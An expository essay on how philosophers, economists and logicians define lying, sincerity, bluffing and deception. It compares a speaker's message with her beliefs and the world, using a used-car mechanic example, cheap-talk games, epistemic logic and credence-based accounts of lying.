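# Sincerity, Lying and Deception Defined by a Speaker's Message and Beliefs

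## Message, belief and world: the three things being compared

A lie, on the most common philosophical account, is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to be believed. A speaker is sincere when what they say matches what they believe. Deception is harder to define, since a speaker can leave someone with a false belief without saying anything false. Philosophers have argued over these definitions since antiquity, and economists and logicians have more recently expressed them mathematically. Nearly all of the definitions compare a message with the speaker's belief, the state of the world (the fact the message is about), or both. Some also consider what the hearer comes to believe, or why the speaker spoke.

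A message can be compared with a belief or with the world only if it has an accepted meaning, which is the set of states that the message picks out by shared convention. The accepted meaning of "the car is sound" is the set of all states in which the car is sound. Comparing this meaning with the speaker's belief and comparing it with the facts can give opposite results, but only when the speaker is wrong about the world, as speakers often are.

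### A mechanic, a test and a buyer

Suppose half of all used cars are sound. A mechanic has a test that 90% of sound cars pass and 90% of unsound cars fail. She tests a car, keeps the result to herself, and tells a buyer, "The car is sound."

What she believes depends on the result. Her credence, the probability between 0 and 1 that she gives to a claim, starts at 0.5, and Bayes' rule gives the credence she should hold once she has seen the evidence. It takes the probability that the car is sound and passes, and divides it by the probability that a car passes at all:

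$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.9\times 0.5}{0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 0.5}=0.9$$

After a failed test the same calculation gives

$$P(\text{sound}\mid\text{fail})=\frac{0.1\times 0.5}{0.1\times 0.5+0.9\times 0.5}=0.1$$

Counting cars gives the same answer. Of 1,000 cars, 500 are sound, and 450 of those pass. Of the 500 unsound cars, 50 pass. So 500 cars pass, and 450 of them are sound.

The mechanic's credence equals the test's accuracy only because half of the cars are sound. If 95% of them were, her credence that a car is sound would still be about 0.68 after a failed test, and she could say "the car is sound" while thinking it more likely than not. We should therefore compare her message with her credence, not with the test result. With the original numbers, a credence of 0.9 is close enough to belief and 0.1 to disbelief, but credences nearer the middle are harder to classify.

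The mechanic's message is the same in all four of the cases below.

| | The car is sound | The car is unsound |
|---|---|---|
| She believes that it is sound (the test was a pass) | Sincere truth | Honest mistake |
| She believes that it is unsound (the test was a fail) | Accidental truth | False lie |

Nobody disputes what to call the sincere truth or the false lie. In the other two cells, the honest mistake and the accidental truth, the speaker's belief is false, and philosophers have stock examples of both. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), James Edwin Mahon's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the honest mistake with a man called George, who tells someone that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction. The statement is false, but George does not believe it to be false, so he is not lying. The survey's example of the accidental truth comes from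 Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall". A prisoner in the Spanish Civil War thinks that his comrade is hiding with cousins, but tells his interrogators that the man is in the cemetery. The comrade has gone to the cemetery, and the guards arrest him there.

Even a perfectly honest mechanic will sometimes call an unsound car "sound" by mistake, because one in ten of the cars that pass her test is unsound. The share of false "sound" reports that are lies also depends on how often mechanics say "sound" after a car fails the test.

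### Cases that do not fit the table

Suppose the car has failed the test and the mechanic says, "I drove it home last night without any trouble." She did, and she believes she did, but the buyer concludes that the car is sound. By the table this is a sincere truth, yet it misleads the buyer much as a lie would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example. John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino that week, and she answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. He has, but she also went on a date with him the night before. Philosophers call such a statement a palter or a misleading truth.

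An exaggeration that everyone discounts raises the reverse difficulty. Suppose sellers grade their cars from 0 to 10, and all of them add two points. A car that deserves a 6 is advertised as an 8, and buyers subtract two to arrive at 6. The seller has said something she believes is false, but the buyer ends up with an accurate belief. A seller who advertised the 6 would do worse, because buyers would read it as a 4. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, showed that such inflation can persist among fully rational parties even when misstatements are costly and bigger ones cost more. The speaker in his model nearly always claims more than the truth, and the hearer expects this and adjusts. Some information is lost near the top of the scale, because cars that deserve an 8, a 9 or a 10 are all advertised as a 10. In Kartik's model, the best types likewise share the highest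 messages. His real-world example is a stock analyst who gives inflated recommendations for a company that has an underwriting relationship with his firm.

Suppose instead that the mechanic never ran the test. Her credence is still 0.5, and she says "the car is sound" because she wants to go to lunch. This is an indifferent claim: she believes neither the statement nor its denial, so she belongs in neither row of the table. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a related case, which he called bullshit, as speech with no concern for how things really are. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, point out that not caring about the truth and having no belief about it are separate conditions. Frankfurt came to accept that advertisers who do not care what is true may still know their product's faults, in which case they are also lying. One test of indifference to the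 truth that Stokke and Fallis explore is whether the speaker would have said the same thing, for the same reason, had she believed the opposite. By this test, a mechanic who calls every car sound in order to sell it is indifferent to the truth, even when she has tested the car and it passed.

Philosophers disagree about whether a speaker with no belief either way can lie. Under the usual definition, a speaker lies only if she believes her statement is false, so the claim about the untested car is not a lie. Seana Shiffrin, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that people who assert something without qualification while agnostic about it are lying. Thomas Carson likewise thinks it is enough that the speaker does not believe what she states.

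### The exchange as a game

To say anything exact about the hearer, one needs a model of how he responds. Economists use the sender-receiver game, whose standard version comes from Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*. A better-informed sender communicates with a receiver, and the receiver then takes an action that determines how well both of them do. The mechanic's case runs as follows:

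1. Chance settles the state of the world: the car is sound or unsound, with equal probability.
2. The mechanic sees a private signal, the pass or the fail.
3. She sends a message.
4. The buyer updates his credence by Bayes' rule, in the light of what he thinks a mechanic in her position would say after each result.
5. He buys the car or walks away, and both of them get their payoffs.

The simplest form of the game does not include the private signal in step 2. In the basic model of Sobel's *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), the sender observes the state itself. The sender therefore knows when a message is false, and the table's cells for the honest mistake and the accidental truth stay empty. Argenziano, Squintani and Severinov dropped this assumption in *A Numerical Analysis of Strategic Information Acquisition and Transmission* (2011), which extended Crawford and Sobel's model to senders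 whose own information may be noisy.

An equilibrium of the game is a set of strategies where no player gains by changing their own and the hearer's beliefs follow from the speaker's strategy by Bayes' rule. Suppose the buyer gains 1 from buying a sound car, loses 2 from buying an unsound one, and gets nothing if he walks away. Suppose also that the mechanic wants him to choose well, because a satisfied buyer will come back to her for repairs. If she reports honestly and he hears "sound", his credence that the car is sound becomes 0.9 and he buys, for an expected gain of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If he hears "unsound", it becomes 0.1 and he walks away. The mechanic has no reason to report otherwise, so honest reporting is an equilibrium.

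Suppose instead that the mechanic earns a commission on every sale. If the buyer trusted the word "sound", she would use it after a fail as readily as after a pass. The buyer can work this out, so her words don't change his credence of 0.5. Buying at that credence has an expected value of 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so he doesn't buy. The mechanic loses sales she could have made if she had been able to commit to honesty.

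In both versions talk is cheap in the technical sense that a message affects payoffs only through what the hearer does in response. Nothing rewards the truth directly, but a misinformed hearer makes bad decisions, and those decisions hurt the speaker too when the speaker's interests are close enough to the hearer's. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call it a verbal confusion to conclude that cheap talk must be worthless.

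In their intermediate case, a worker called Sally knows her own ability and would like an employer to think it somewhat higher than it is, though not so high that she gets a job she cannot handle. Precise claims would not be credible, because if the employer subtracted a fixed amount from whatever she said, she would add that amount to her claim. Vague claims can still be credible, because if the employer will only ever conclude that her ability is "low", "middling" or "high", the next category up may be a bigger exaggeration than she wants. Crawford and Sobel proved the general result that the sender in effect reports only the interval containing her observation, and that the most informative communication possible becomes coarser as the two sides' interests diverge.

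An equilibrium determines what a hearer can infer from a message, but not what the words mean. Farrell and Rabin note that it is also an equilibrium for Sally to say "my ability is low" when it is high, and the reverse, as long as the employer reads her that way. A mechanic and a buyer could share the same backwards code, and the buyer would learn as much as he would from honest reports. Every cheap-talk game even has an equilibrium in which the speaker babbles and the hearer ignores everything. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd where the two parties share a language and have no conflict of interest. They argue that real people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. A theory of lying therefore has to take accepted meaning from outside the equilibrium. If a message meant whatever the hearer correctly inferred from it, an exaggeration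 that the hearer correctly discounted could never be called false.

### Where the belief test comes from

The idea that a speaker's belief determines whether he is lying goes back at least to Augustine's *De mendacio* (c. 395). Augustine argued that someone who says a false thing while thinking it true does not lie, though he may be rash to believe it, and that someone who says a true thing while thinking it false does lie. He said the liar has a "double heart", because he holds one thought to be true and utters another in its place. In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas's question on lying in the *Summa Theologiae* separated the falsity of what someone says from the will to say something false and from the intention to deceive. He defined lying by the will to say something false. On his view, deceiving somebody completes a lie but is not necessary for one, just as a heavy object is still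 heavy when something keeps it from falling. Most modern definitions keep the belief condition and also require an intention to deceive. The definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely accepted does not require the statement to be false. It has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it.

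### What the accounts disagree about

One dispute is over whether the hearer matters. A child who tells her friend that she has no homework, when she knows she does, is lying on the usual definition even if the friend does not believe her. Sobel goes further and counts a message as a lie if the speaker believes it is false, regardless of how she expects the hearer to interpret it. Deception does depend on the hearer, because the mechanic cannot deceive a buyer who ignores her. Accounts of deception therefore need some standard for the hearer's beliefs, but they disagree on which one.

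The oldest dispute is whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Augustine imagined two men who each warn or reassure a traveller about a road where robbers are waiting, knowing that the traveller distrusts them. One man says the road is clear so that the traveller will stay away. The other truthfully says there are robbers so that the traveller will walk into them. If lying is willingly saying something false, only the first man has lied. If it is speaking with the will to deceive, only the second has. If either condition is enough, both have lied, and if a lie needs both, neither has. Augustine was sure that a falsehood told in order to deceive is a lie, but left open whether anything else is. Philosophers still disagree. Carson describes a witness who gives false testimony because he fears the defendant, knowing that nobody in court will believe it. The witness doesn't intend to deceive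 anyone, but many people would still say that he lied.

The remaining dispute is whether a liar's statement must be false or whether the liar need only believe it is, a question Joseph Ellin raises in a passage reproduced in Lee's *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*. Dictionaries tend to require falsity, and so does Carson in his main definitions, although he is willing to drop the condition. Ordinary usage favours the belief condition, but not decisively. The linguists Coleman and Kay, whose experiment Sobel describes, wrote eight short stories covering every combination of three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. Each feature made people more likely to call a statement a lie, but the four stories they most often called lies were the four in which the speaker believed the statement was false. If belief is the standard,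 the mechanic who calls a car sound after it fails a test has lied, even if the test was wrong and the car is sound.

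## A lie as a message the speaker believes to be false

The simplest definition of a lie mentions only what a message means and what the speaker believes. Sobel defends a definition of this kind. He borrows from the philosopher J. L. Austin a distinction between what a speaker says, how the audience interprets it, and what happens as a result. Of these three, only what the speaker says matters to whether they lied. Deception, which Sobel defines by the audience's beliefs, depends on how the audience interprets the message, and damage depends on what happens as a result.

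A lie need not succeed, as the child's story about her homework showed, but one could still require the hearer to find the statement possible. Van Ditmarsch (2011), in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders*, rejects this condition because the speaker may not know whether it is met. He uses a riddle in which Anne and Bill each hear a whole number, 0 or higher, and both know that the two numbers are one apart. Anne hears 2 and Bill hears 3. Anne says, "I know your number." This is a lie, because she can't tell whether Bill has 1 or 3. Bill doesn't believe her, because he knows that she has 2 or 4 and that neither would tell her his number. If he had heard 1, he would have thought that she might have 0, and he would have believed her. Since Anne doesn't know which number Bill has, she does the same thing in either case, and it would be odd if she were lying in only one of them.

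Another argument for defining a lie by the speaker's belief concerns what a speaker can control. Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts*, attribute to Kant the point that a speaker controls whether he is sincere but not whether what he says is true. Anyone can therefore keep a rule against saying what they believe to be false, but they could break a rule against saying false things by mistake.

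Sobel's definition of lying leaves out payoffs as well as the hearer's reaction. If it included harm, the question of whether lying does harm would already be settled. He finds that lying need not do harm, because lies that everybody anticipates don't necessarily prevent people from conveying information, and the ability to lie can make people better or worse off.

Sobel's definition counts some innocent speech as lying. Ironic statements are typically lies under it, whereas Augustine exempted jokes. One could reply that the accepted meaning of an ironic remark is the opposite of its literal meaning, but deciding which remarks are ironic usually requires asking how the audience will take them. Sobel also admits that his separation breaks down in models where lying itself lowers the speaker's payoff. Experiments suggest that people's reluctance to lie depends on whether the lie costs somebody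 else money, whether there is an audience, and what others do in similar situations. However, these findings concern when people lie, which a definition of lying doesn't have to predict.

### Sobel's test

Let $\Theta$ be the set of possible states and $\theta$ the actual one. For each set of states $\Theta_0$ there is a message, $m_{\Theta_0}$, which everyone understands to mean "the state is in $\Theta_0$". When the actual state is $\theta$, the message is

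- a lie if $\theta \notin \Theta_0$,
- true if $\theta \in \Theta_0$,
- the whole truth if $\Theta_0 = \{\theta\}$.

Suppose a used car has a grade of 1, 2 or 3. Seven messages name at least one grade. If the car is a 2, four of them are true ("2", "1 or 2", "2 or 3" and "1, 2 or 3"), but only "2" is the whole truth. The other three ("1", "3" and "1 or 3") are lies. Sobel notes that one could call a vague truth a lie of omission, but he prefers to say that it is true and not the whole truth.

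A strategy is a plan that assigns a message to every state. It is honest if the message is true in every state, completely honest if the message is the whole truth in every state, and dishonest if the message is a lie in at least one state. A seller who would call a grade 1 car a grade 3 has a dishonest strategy even when her car is a grade 3 and she says so.

Whether a message is a lie depends on its accepted meaning, but speakers and listeners don't have to follow that meaning. A message without an accepted meaning is neither true nor a lie. Sobel illustrates this with Hendricks and McAfee's model of military feints, in which an attacker divides her resources between two fronts and the defender sees an imperfect signal of the division. The attacker may well mislead the defender, but Sobel finds no lie in the model because it gives the signals no accepted meaning. Whether a message is a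 lie can also depend on the choice of states. If an exam has a top score of 50, a student who reports a 51 is lying only if the language gives "51" a meaning.

Sobel's test also works when the hearer mishears, because whether the speaker lied depends on her own words. Sobel also allows a variant based on what the hearer heard. A speaker who knows that her audience uses a different dialect could then choose words that are false in her dialect but true in theirs.

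### Honest and dishonest words for the same information

The backwards code that a mechanic and a buyer might share is one case of a general result about cheap talk. Suppose that in equilibrium the seller reveals only whether her car is a 1. She can do this in plain language or by swapping the two messages.

| Grade | Plain wording | Swapped wording | What the buyer concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "1" | "2 or 3" | The car is a 1 |
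| 2 | "2 or 3" | "1" | The car is a 2 or a 3 |
| 3 | "2 or 3" | "1" | The car is a 2 or a 3 |

With the swapped wording the seller lies whatever the grade.

Sobel proves the general result with a lemma about relabelling. Take any cheap-talk equilibrium and any one-to-one relabelling $\pi$ of the messages. Let the speaker send $\pi(m)$ wherever she used to send $m$, and let the hearer believe and do after $\pi(m)$ what he used to believe and do after $m$. Payoffs do not depend on the messages, so nobody has a new reason to act differently, and the result is again an equilibrium. Therefore, whenever the hearer's action varies with the message, an equilibrium in which the speaker's strategy is dishonest can produce the same actions in the same states. An equilibrium that conveys no information can also contain lies. If every seller says "the car is a 3", those whose car is a 1 or a 2 are lying,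 even though the buyer ignores the message.

Relabelling can also replace lies with truths. In the Crawford–Sobel game, the speaker in effect reveals only an interval containing the state, and every equilibrium outcome has a version in which she reports that interval truthfully. She therefore never has to lie, although the conflict of interest prevents any equilibrium from revealing every state exactly.

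The definition is useful even though swapping the words can change nothing for anybody. That result holds only where messages don't directly affect anyone's payoff and the hearer has worked out the code. In the disclosure games of Grossman and Milgrom, the penalty for a false claim is so large that the speaker never makes one, though she may be as vague as she likes. A seller who used the swapped wording there would incur the penalty every time. Other models that Sobel mentions include hearers who take every message literally, and such a buyer would draw the wrong conclusion from every swapped message. In both kinds of model, accepted meaning affects what people do, and the definition of a lie is the same.

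### When the speaker does not know the state

Sobel's formula compares the message with the state and does not include beliefs. It matches his verbal definition only because the speaker in his basic model observes the state.

Sobel remarks that the distinction between belief and objective truth arises only if the speaker may have "statistically inaccurate beliefs". If he means beliefs that depart from Bayes' rule, the distinction can also arise without them. The mechanic with the 90% test has the credences that Bayes' rule gives her, but she is still sometimes wrong. Suppose she tests 1,000 cars, half of them sound, and faithfully reports every pass as "sound" and every fail as "unsound". She will call 50 unsound cars sound and 50 sound cars unsound. Those 100 reports are lies under the formula but not under the definition in words. If she reversed every report, 900 would be lies under the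 formula and all 1,000 would be lies under the definition in words.

The formula would also leave her with almost nothing honest to say, because a car that has passed may still be unsound. The only message she can be sure is true is that the car is either sound or unsound.

Later in the article, Sobel drops the assumption that the speaker knows the state. The speaker instead receives a signal $\omega$, which is correlated with the state. Sobel suggests that accepted meanings should be about $\omega$, and says that the definition extends "trivially" on this assumption. The mechanic's message then means "the car passed the test". If the car did pass, she has told the truth whatever its condition, so an honest mistake about it is not a lie.

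Taking the mechanic's message to be "the car passed" does solve the problem, but it also means that she can't have made an honest mistake about the car. Somebody who says "the car is sound" is normally talking about the car. If the engine fails the next morning, the buyer wants to say that the mechanic told him something false without lying to him. But if her messages can only be about test results, she told him nothing false, because the car did pass.

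Sobel also considers speakers who still make claims about the state when their information is incomplete. In one example with three states, the speaker learns that the state is 1 or 2 and says, "It is 1 or 3." Her message is a lie by the original test if the state is 2, and true if it is 1. In a second example, she learns that the state is 2 or 3 and says, "It is 3," which is a lie if the state is 2.

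Sobel does not settle how to judge these messages. He says that the first "should be evaluated given the sender's information", then that he views each as a lie in one particular state, and then that one could also view both as lies given what the speaker observed. He appears to name the wrong state for the first message. In both his 2019 manuscript and the published text, he calls "1 or 3" a lie given state 3, but the message is true in that state, and the speaker has already ruled that state out. The state must be 2, as in his previous sentence.

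We can judge a message by the speaker's information in two ways. On a strict reading, she lies if her message rules out at least one state she still thinks possible. On a lenient reading, she lies only if it rules out all of them.

| She has learned | She says | Judged by the state | Strict reading | Lenient reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | "1 or 2" | True | Not a lie | Not a lie |
| 1 or 2 | "1 or 3" | True in 1, a lie in 2 | Lie | Not a lie |
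| 2 or 3 | "3" | True in 3, a lie in 2 | Lie | Not a lie |
| 1 or 2 | "3" | Lie | Lie | Lie |

If the true state determines whether a statement is a lie, then in the two middle rows luck decides whether a speaker with the same information and the same words is lying. The strict reading avoids this. Sobel seems to lean towards it when he turns to probabilities, because he says a speaker is lying if she says "the state is $\theta_1$" while thinking it only highly likely. But only the lenient reading matches his phrase, a statement that the speaker believes to be false. On that reading neither of his two examples is a lie, because in both the speaker says something that she neither believes nor disbelieves.

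The speaker's information in these examples is incomplete but never wrong. If she has learned that the state is 1 or 2, then it is 1 or 2. So if she says only what she has learned, her message is true, and anything she has ruled out is false. She therefore cannot make an honest mistake or accidentally say something true that she believes is false. A model can include those cases only if speakers' beliefs can be wrong.

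### Truthful, lying and bluffing announcements

Logics of belief can model such speakers. Van Ditmarsch uses models that consist of a set of possible states and, for each agent, arrows from each state to the states the agent considers possible there. An agent believes a claim $p$ in a state if $p$ is true in every state that her arrows lead to from it. Her arrows from the actual state need not lead back to it, so she can be certain of something false. The formula $B_a p$ means that agent $a$ believes $p$, and $\neg$ means "not".

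When $a$ announces $p$, van Ditmarsch distinguishes three cases by what must be true of her beliefs beforehand.

| Announcement | Precondition | In ordinary terms |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | $B_a p$ | She believes it |
| Lying | $B_a \neg p$ | She believes it is false |
| Bluffing | $\neg(B_a p \vee B_a \neg p)$ | She believes neither |

If her beliefs are consistent, exactly one of the three preconditions holds. None of them says whether $p$ is true. Van Ditmarsch uses "truthful" to mean honest, so a truthful announcement can be false. The honest mistake is a truthful announcement made when $\neg p \wedge B_a p$ holds, that is, when $p$ is false and she believes it. The accidental truth is a lying announcement made when $p$ is true. The bluffing announcement is the indifferent claim, and Sobel's two examples both belong there. (Sobel himself uses the word "bluff" for something else, a message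 that deceives the hearer to the speaker's advantage.)

A second version of the riddle contains both a lie and an honest mistake. Anne again has 2 and Bill has 3, but Anne begins truthfully with "I do not know your number." Bill replies, "I know your number." He is lying, because he still cannot tell whether she has 2 or 4. Anne reasons that Bill could not know her number if he had 3, but could if he had 1, since her first statement ruled out her having 0. She concludes that he has 1 and announces that she knows his number. Her announcement is false but truthful, because she believes it. Bill can now infer that she has 2, since she could not have believed his claim if she had 4. What he said has become true, but it was a lie when he said it, because the precondition concerns his beliefs at the time.

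Van Ditmarsch treats separately an outside observer who knows everything, whom he calls "god or the devil". This speaker believes $p$ exactly when $p$ is true, so the precondition for lying is just $\neg p$, and bluffing is impossible. The speaker in Sobel's basic model is in the same position, so his formula is right for her and wrong only for speakers who know less.

In an earlier paper, *On the Logic of Lying*, van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues (2010) define lying that $p$ as communicating $p$ in the belief that $\neg p$, with the intent to be believed. But they take the same shortcut in their logic of public announcements, where an announcement only has to be false to count as a lie. They acknowledge that they switch between knowledge and belief.

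### What the announcement does to the hearer

Van Ditmarsch models a lie that $p$ by removing the hearer's arrows to states where the speaker does not believe $p$, while leaving the speaker's own arrows unchanged. The hearer comes to believe that she believes $p$ and, if he takes her to be well informed, that $p$ is true. The standard logic of public announcements cannot model a false announcement, because everyone deletes the states in which the announcement is false, including the actual state. Treating a lie as a false announcement that everybody accepts also fails, because the liar would then come to believe it too.

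For a speaker $a$, a hearer $b$ and any claims $\varphi$ and $\psi$, the rule for lies is

$$[\text{lie}_a\,\varphi]\,B_b\psi \;\leftrightarrow\; \big(B_a\neg\varphi \rightarrow B_b[\text{truth}_a\,\varphi]\,\psi\big)$$

The left side means that after $a$ lies that $\varphi$, $b$ believes $\psi$. The right side means that if $a$ believes $\varphi$ is false, then $b$ believes that $\psi$ holds after a truthful announcement of $\varphi$. The hearer therefore updates his beliefs as though the speaker had been sincere. The rule for bluffing differs only in its precondition. The hearer's final beliefs thus depend on his earlier beliefs and on how he treats announcements that contradict them, but not on which of the three kinds of announcement the speaker made.

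| | He thought $p$ possible | He already believed $\neg p$ |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting hearer | Believes $p$ | Accepts $p$ and has inconsistent beliefs |
| Sceptical hearer | Believes $p$ | Rejects $p$ and still believes $\neg p$ |
| Revising hearer | Believes $p$ | Gives up $\neg p$ and believes $p$ |

The table assumes that the hearer takes the speaker to be well informed. A trusting hearer who already believed the opposite of what he is told has no arrows left, so he counts as believing everything, including contradictions. Van Ditmarsch compares trusting hearers to the characters in *The Invention of Lying*. In the film, a man with 300 dollars in his account tells a bank clerk that he has 800, and she concludes that her screen must be wrong and pays him. Most bank clerks are closer to the sceptical hearer, who must also decide whether the speaker is mistaken, bluffing or lying.

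### Saying "p" and saying "I believe that p"

The distinction between lying and bluffing is less firm than the three preconditions make it seem. Suppose the mechanic has not tested the car. If she says "the car is sound", she is bluffing. If she says "I believe the car is sound", she is lying, because she knows she has no such belief. Van Ditmarsch prefers to call both statements bluffs. He shows that one can rewrite any announcement without the redundant "I believe", and he applies the test to the rewritten form.

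One could instead hold that a flat assertion always tells the hearer that the speaker believes it. Then the mechanic's plain "the car is sound" also conveys that she believes the car is sound, which she knows to be false. This is one way to support Shiffrin's and Carson's view that a speaker with no belief either way can lie. The disagreement is then partly about whether the accepted meaning of "the car is sound" concerns the car alone.

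### Adding an intention to deceive

Van Ditmarsch leaves the speaker's intentions out of his logic on purpose, although he thinks that lying ordinarily involves one. Other logicians write the intention into the formula. With $C_{ij}p$ for "$i$ communicates $p$ to $j$" and $I_i$ for "$i$ intends that", Heidenreich (2016), in *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions*, sets out a definition from a 2010 paper by Sakama and co-authors:

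$$C_{ij}\,p \;\wedge\; B_i\neg p \;\wedge\; I_i B_j\,p$$

On this definition, a speaker lies when she says $p$ to the hearer, believes that $p$ is false, and intends the hearer to believe $p$. The hearer's actual reaction still doesn't matter, so the child whose friend doubts her is lying too. The ironist and Carson's frightened witness are not lying.

The indifferent claim has a formula as well. Caminada, and Sakama and co-authors after him, define Frankfurt's "bullshit" as

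$$C_i\,p \;\wedge\; \neg B_i\,p \;\wedge\; \neg B_i\neg p$$

The belief condition is the same as van Ditmarsch's for bluffing. An estate agent who says that previous tenants were satisfied, though he never met them, would meet it. Sakama and co-authors add a second version in which the speaker also intends to be believed. Heidenreich reports that they conclude a speaker who wants to mislead should prefer this to a lie where possible, because it departs less from what he believes. They also think a lie should be no stronger than it needs to be, because the liar has to keep what he says later consistent with it. However, the formula covers only speakers with no belief, so it leaves out Frankfurt's advertisers who know their product's faults.

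Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2015), in *A formal account of dishonesty*, develop this into a single logic of belief, intention and communication. They give two definitions of lying, treat lies told for a further objective as a separate case, and define bullshit, withholding information and half-truths in the same logic.

Small changes to these formulas affect which cases count as lies. Caminada's *Truth, Lies and BS* defines a lie as an utterance of $p$ by someone who knows that $\neg p$. Nobody can know a falsehood, so $p$ must be false, and a speaker who accidentally tells the truth, like Sartre's prisoner, does not lie under this definition. Barry O'Neill's 2003 definition uses belief instead of knowledge. By his rules of communication, a speaker who says $p$ while believing $\neg p$ intends the hearer to believe that she believes $p$. In van Ditmarsch's logic, a trusting hearer also first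 comes to believe that the speaker believes $p$.

Heidenreich counts this as a small fault in O'Neill's definition, because the speaker ought to intend the hearer to believe $p$ itself. He rejects Caminada's 2009 definition, which requires only a statement and the speaker's disbelief in it, because it includes neither a hearer nor an intention to deceive. The 2010 definition by Sakama and co-authors is the first that he finds fully satisfactory. His five criteria come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey, and one of them is the intention to deceive. His verdict therefore shows which formulas match the most common philosophical definition, but it is not an argument against someone like Sobel, who rejects the intention to deceive as a criterion.

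### When "not believed" means "believed false"

Languages for communicating software agents have often excluded lies. In the FIPA standard, a widely used language for messages between programs, an agent may send an "inform" message only if it believes the content. Icard and colleagues point out that every well-formed assertion in this language is therefore sincere. They add that outsiders cannot check whether an agent has followed this rule, because it concerns the agent's private mental state.

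Their own model, a set of logical rules that a computer program applies to a described situation, drops the requirement. It has one list of what the speaker believes and another of what is true in the world. A statement is honest if its content follows from the first list and true if it follows from the second, so all four combinations of honesty and truth are possible. They test the model on a simplified version of Sartre's story in which the prisoner, Pablo, answers twice. Pablo believes his comrade is at the family's house, but the comrade is at the cemetery. When Pablo says "Madrid", which is on neither list, the program returns an "objective lie". When he says "the cemetery", which is only on the list of what is true, it returns an "erroneous lie", another name for the accidental truth. It classifies an honest mistake as an "erroneous truth". The rules don't include an intention to deceive,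 so they too define lying by message and belief alone.

The model cannot represent a speaker who has no opinion, because its rules treat anything missing from a list as false. If the mechanic never tested the car, "the car is sound" is missing from the list of her beliefs, and the program treats her as if she believed the car to be unsound. If she then says that it is sound, the program classes her as dishonest and her statement as an objective lie or an erroneous lie, depending on the car's actual condition. Icard and colleagues say that the model therefore cannot express bullshit. The result agrees with Shiffrin and Carson, but only because of this limitation.

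The gap also affects the program's moral verdicts. One of its rules encodes Kant's absolute duty of honesty, which any dishonest statement violates. A mechanic who guesses and a mechanic who hides a failed test break this rule in the same way. Someone who thinks the second mechanic acted worse would have to add a third category of belief for the program to distinguish the two cases.

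## Speakers who are unsure: sincerity when belief comes in degrees

Suppose a mechanic's evidence leaves her with a credence of 0.3 that a car is sound, and she tells the buyer, "The car is sound." She thinks the statement is more than twice as likely to be false as true, but she also thinks it might be true, so it seems too strong to say that she believes it is false. If her credence were 0.6, she would think the statement more likely true than false but would still sound surer than she is. Definitions that treat belief as all-or-nothing can't distinguish these cases. In van Ditmarsch's logic, both statements are bluffs because she isn't certain either way, and so is a claim about a car she has never looked at.

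Marsili's *Lying as a scalar phenomenon* (2014) gives an example in which this seems wrong. Erwin asks Niels whether his cat is dead. Niels knows how much Erwin loves the cat and says no, although his credence that the cat is dead is 0.6. Marsili calls the answer a lie because Niels is inclined to think the opposite of what he said.

### Four rules and the same five credences

There are at least four ways to say how unsure a speaker must be before a flat statement is insincere.

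- On a threshold rule, she lies if her credence that the statement is false reaches a fixed level. Thomas Carson's version requires her to think it at least probably false. Marsili takes "probably", for the sake of argument, to mean a credence of 0.75.
- On the comparative rule, which Marsili defends, she lies if she is more confident that the statement is false than that it is true.
- On an overstatement rule, she is insincere if she has less confidence than her words convey. The linguist Jörg Meibauer suggests that expressing certainty while uncertain may be a kind of lying.
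- On the worse-off requirement, proposed by Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, she lies only if she expects a hearer who trusts her to end up with a less accurate credence in what she said.

To compare them, suppose that "the car is sound" conveys a credence of 0.8, and that a buyer who starts at 0.5 moves to 0.8 if he trusts the mechanic.

| Her credence that the car is sound | Threshold rule (0.75) | Comparative rule | Overstatement rule | Worse-off requirement |
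|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| 0.3 | Not met | Met | Met | Met |
| 0.6 | Not met | Not met | Met | Met |
| 0.7 | Not met | Not met | Met | Not met |
| 0.9 | Not met | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The last column is calculated from the distance between the mechanic's credence and the buyer's. She can judge his accuracy only by her own credence, so she expects to make him less accurate if she moves him further from it. If her credence is 0.6, she moves him from 0.1 away to 0.2 away, and if it is 0.7, she moves him from 0.2 away to 0.1 away. The dividing line is 0.65, halfway between his old and new credences, so it depends on the buyer as well as on her.

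Marsili objects that the threshold rule's threshold is arbitrary. If a credence of 0.75 that the statement is false is enough for a lie, it is hard to see why 0.7 or 0.6 is not. The same objection could be made to the comparative rule, since nobody can feel the difference between 0.49 and 0.51. But 0.5 at least marks a change in the speaker's attitude, from thinking her statement more likely true to thinking it more likely false. In *Lying and Insincerity*, Marsili allows that the boundary may be fuzzy, with cases becoming clearer as the speaker grows more confident that her statement is false.

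### Lying as a risk to the hearer

Krauss arrives at the worse-off requirement by asking what makes liars blameworthy. People act on their credences and tend to get what they want when those credences are accurate. A liar expects to make her hearer's credences less accurate, and so exposes him to the risk of not getting what he wants. The surer she is that her statement is false, the greater the risk she thinks she is imposing, and the more she is to blame.

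On this view, it is odd to require that a liar outright disbelieve what she says. Someone with a credence of 0.6 that it will rain may be too unsure to count as believing it. If she says that it won't rain, she still expects to mislead anyone who trusts her, though less than a speaker who is sure of rain would. Krauss compares the belief requirement to a definition of theft that covers only property worth at least $100. Taking $40 would be wrong for the same reason as taking $100, so we would want to know why it had a different name.

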